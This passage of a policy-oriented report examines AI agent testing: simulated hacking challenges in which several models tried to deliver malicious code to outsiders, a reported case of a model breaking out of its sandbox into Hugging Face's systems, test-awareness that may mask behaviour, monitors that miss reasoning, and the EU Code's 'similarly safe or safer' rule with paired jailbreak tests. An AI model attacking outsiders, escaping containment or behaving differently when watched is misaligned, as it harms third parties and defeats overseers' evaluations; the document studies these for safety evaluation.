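The replays are themselves surrogates for the incident, since a model wrote the tools' responses. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible simulation in only 9% of the runs the researchers checked most closely, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain the main result. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because too many of its runs showed suspicion of a simulation.

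### A hundred new scenarios

The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was specific to one exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
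| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is weak reassurance because it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 also made none, but that result is doubtful because Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, whose reasoning raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports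 that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

Astra's 32% may be too high, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the context limit before the turn limit.

Another simulation gave very different rates. Anthropic recreated an incident from one of its own exercises, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 had attempted delivery 1% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 had done so 0.3% of the time. The two teams counted different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both simulations, while the rate for Mythos 5.1 differed a hundredfold, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than either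 rate.

### The model, the tested configuration and the product

The live incident involved a real software project and a real maintainer, so it is enough to show that Mythos 5 can attack real people while pursuing a task. The replays also show that better information about the target often fails to stop it.

The 21% belongs to one configuration: this challenge, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off.

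The test's implications for customers depend on which product they use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. The missing classifiers therefore make little difference between the test and what invited customers use, but those customers' tasks, instructions and network limits may still differ greatly from AISI's.

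Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents in its own exercises, which don't include the UK incident. Three out of three is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with classifiers that miss more than half of such incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real.

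Multiplying the rate of attempted attacks in tests by the share that safeguards miss gives a rough estimate of how often a product would cause harm, but the estimate could be much too low for long tasks. If agents attack in 21% of such tasks and safeguards miss 10% of attacks, the estimate is 2.1%. Agents on long tasks keep trying, however, and each attempt is another chance to get past the safeguards. Testing the product with its safeguards on would measure the rate of harm directly, provided that the environment is sealed.

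Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That judgement is plausible, but it depends on what tasks people give Claude, and neither the exercise nor the replays measured that.

### What a report on an agent test should state

A report should list each safeguard as on or off and name the products that ship with the same settings, because "safeguards off" means something different for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5.

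A red-team report should also list the agent's tools and specify whether they were real or simulated, whether the agent could reach the internet, and what instructions it had about scope. It should include any limits on turns and text, since these can cut an attack short.

The report should also give the effect of cues that reveal a test, which a team can measure by running the test with and without them. AISI, for example, told the agent in its instructions that it was in a hacking competition, so the agent could reasonably expect some targets to be simulated. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs of evaluation awareness affecting a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

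Counting mentions of a test in the model's reasoning isn't enough. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between an earlier stage of o3's training and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing this reasoning down.

Finally, the report should give a matched production figure if one exists, and explain how the evaluators matched the cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Those figures would be useful for comparison with a test of the same two behaviours, but not with the UK exercise. If one session in a thousand involved a hacking task, 8,600 sessions would contain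 about nine. Even if none of the nine included an attack on an outsider, the true rate on such tasks could be as high as 28%. A production figure should therefore come with the number of relevant decisions as well as the number of sessions.

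## Rules and practices that let one model version stand for another

Developers change their models more often than anyone can test them thoroughly, so results for one version often have to be used for the next. The tested version is a surrogate, though usually a much closer one than another company's model. EU rules explicitly allow this substitution under stated conditions. Substitution also happens by accident, when the version people use differs from the one evaluators tested.

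### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

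Under Appendix 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer can skip some requirements for a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this case separately for each risk. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
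- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with the developer's own models. It does the same for another company's model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

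- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater.

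The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The table shows what the developer gains.

| Requirement | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Access after release (Measure 3.5) | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
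| Regular updates (Measure 7.6) | The developer updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
| Publication (Measure 10.2) | The developer publishes a summary of its report where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Not required |

The developer must still assess the new model and justify the status in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the reference lost its status because someone found a dangerous weakness that the new model shares. The developer's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, continue in the meantime.

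### Legal standing and use so far

The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had said it would not sign.

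CSET also wrote that signatories would have a "presumption of conformity", but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

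Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But a model on the market before the chapter came out can already serve as a reference. A developer may therefore compare a new model with an old one that has never been through the full assessment.

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it relies on the provision. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a developer that uses it no longer has to publish a summary of its report. A template safety framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a section on similarly safe or safer models, which shows that some people expected developers to use the provision.

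The provision may matter most for models somewhat behind the leaders. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The Code's chairs drafted the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in an accompanying statement that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years.

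### What the benchmark comparison can miss

The benchmark condition suits tests of dangerous ability. A model that knows less about pathogens than its predecessor is probably less useful to a bioterrorist. But Gray Swan's competitions showed that a model's ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. The condition would give the wrong result for a benchmark that counts refusals, because a lower score on it is worse.

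Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that the benchmark comparison is only one of the conditions, and that a developer can't ignore a safeguard it knows it has weakened. The rule also saves scarce effort and money. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so evaluating every minor update would delay each one by a month. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

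The reply is convincing only if the developer looks for differences in resistance to attack. The Code covers differences that the developer knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a developer that never measures refusals under attack may sincerely know of none.

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot slightly so that it stops refusing harmless questions about computer security. On a benchmark of hacking skill, the old version scores 61% and the new one 60%. The architecture and filters are the same, so the update seems to qualify as similarly safe for the risk of cyberattacks.

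In a paired test, the developer would run 400 jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks once on each version, with the same settings. The judge wouldn't know which version wrote which response.

| | Works on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on old version | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Fails on old version | 15 | 365 | 380 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The success rate has risen from 5% to 8%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 400 attacks, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09). Comparing the versions attack by attack removes the variation between attacks and leaves only the 18 whose outcome changed, of which 15 now succeed. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

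The updated version fails on 15 attacks that the old version had resisted. A developer who replayed only the 20 jailbreaks that beat the old version would miss these new failures, and the update would look like an improvement because only 17 of the 20 still work.

Showing that two versions are equally safe takes more data than showing that they differ. Suppose that, of 400 attacks, nine had started working on the new version and nine had stopped, leaving the success rate unchanged. The true rate could still have risen by about 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rise of more than 1 point, the developer would need about 1,700 attacks. The developer should also run a new search for jailbreaks on both versions, with the same budget for each, to allow for attackers who adapt.

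Once the developer has the result in the table, the change in refusals is a known difference, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether it increases the risk "materially". The Code gives no numerical threshold, and the AI Office can challenge the developer's judgement.

### External validity and the duty to update

Two other parts of the Code should help catch such changes. Evaluations under the full process must have external validity, meaning their results hold outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest that developers show this by documenting the test environment, its variety, and how it differs from real use. Evaluators must also work at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to bring out a model's abilities, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. Where a developer relies on safeguards, the evaluation must test them against attacks such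 as jailbreaks.

These are good requirements, but they don't limit how far a test may differ from reality. NASA's modelling standard goes a little further by requiring engineers to state which limits they exceeded and by how much.

The developer must also update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

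- material changes to the model's abilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into products
- serious incidents or near misses, including those that involve a similar model
- developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests

If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In the example above, the retraining would require a new report if the drop in refusals is material, which the developer can know only by measuring it.

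UK AISI describes similar triggers for testing, including a model that exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, a significant update, and a new feature such as web search. A retrained chatbot with an unchanged benchmark score would not meet the benchmark trigger, and whether it met the update trigger would depend on what counts as significant.

The Code's glossary defines "model", for developers' comparisons under Appendix 2, as a single version with its particular tools and safeguards. A status that covers the public version of a chatbot therefore doesn't automatically cover a version for approved customers with some safeguards removed. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations have focused mostly on standard public releases and have covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently. It also finds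 that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make developers' results hard to compare.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Outside evaluators often receive a model before training or safety adjustments are finished. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests by Apollo, an organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers. In April 2026, Apollo tested what it calls a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, along with earlier checkpoints and older models. By that description, the result applies to one saved version, which someone judged to be close to the released one.

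Whether an earlier checkpoint was close enough to the final model depends on the finding. A few more days of training are unlikely to change a model's knowledge of chemistry much, but they could change its refusals. They could also change which attacks work on it, as with Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks. A system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model) should therefore name the checkpoint behind each result and describe any training that followed. A short paired test of the final version would be better still.

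The mismatch was much larger in a case from April 2025. Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better answer from anonymous chatbots. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it placed around 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but few readers would have realised how much the difference mattered.

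LMArena measures which responses people prefer, so the episode doesn't show that either version was less safe. A red team could make the same mistake by attacking whichever version an interface labeled "Llama 4 Maverick" and reporting the result under that name. Tuning a model to please users may well change how readily it refuses requests.

### Testing which model an interface serves

A red team that knows exactly which version it wants to test may still not get it. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and some compress a model to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or retrain it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes that requires only the interface's responses.

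The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two responses to one prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

distance = (average matches between two trusted responses) + (average matches between two interface responses) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

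Suppose two responses from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two responses from the interface. If the interface serves the same model as the copy, a mixed pair, with one response from each, should also match at about 12 positions, giving a distance of about 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

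Some distance will arise by chance, so the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the interface serves something different.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on known changes, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and about ten continuations of each. It detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, but was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. A harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, always detected swaps between models from different families but missed swaps within the Llama family about a quarter of the time.

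Retraining Llama 3 8B with one pass through 1,000 examples, at a low learning rate, changed it enough for the test to detect more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text. A small update intended to improve one skill can therefore change a model's responses to unrelated prompts. This matters for the EU's rule because a developer can't safely assume that such an update leaves refusals unaffected.

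Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They allowed for harmless differences by accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit versions of Meta's published model. Eleven interfaces failed. The threshold for false alarms was 1%, so chance alone would explain fewer than one failure. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its interfaces passed. The paper discloses the connection.)

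If the target runs on an open model, a red team can use the test to check the interface against the published parameters before the exercise starts. If the model is closed, the team has no trusted copy, but it can use the test to compare responses saved on the first day with responses from the last day and see whether the vendor changed anything in between.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the official interfaces of closed models with unofficial resellers. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave responses statistically distinguishable from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. Anyone who red-teamed GPT-5 through that reseller might have been attacking a different model.

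A model that fails the test isn't necessarily less safe. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two interfaces was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The test can also miss differences in how well two models resist attack. If an update changes the responses to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 25 randomly chosen prompts has a 97.5% chance of including none of those affected. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass doesn't certify that an interface is faithful, because the test covers only the samples examined. Red teams would do better to run the test on their own attack prompts, then use a paired test to check whether any difference matters.

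### Risks before the final checkpoint

All of these checks rest on the assumption that the publicly released version is the one to worry about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) disputes this. Its main example is an OpenAI model that, during a test of its hacking skills, broke out of its sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was still in development, so a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late.

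Apollo gives three reasons why testing only that checkpoint is insufficient. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't assess those procedures. Third, models increasingly recognise tests.

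The argument about timing is hard to dispute, since a test in April can't prevent what an earlier version did on the company's network in January. In January, the internal version is the deployed target, with the company's employees as its users, and the released version would be a poor surrogate for it. But Hobbhahn's claim goes too far. Criminals and ordinary customers mostly get access to a model only after its release, so the final version still needs its own tests. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it wants to do the embedded work it recommends.

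Earlier checkpoints can also help explain the final one. For example, someone who saw only the released version of o3 would not have known how often an earlier version mentioned oversight and rewards in its reasoning.

Under the EU's Code, developers must run lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life, including before release, but these don't have to meet the Code's standards of rigour. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months after only light testing.

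Outside evaluators have begun to get earlier access. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised them access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

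Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should be able to learn which versions and uses Apollo could not examine.
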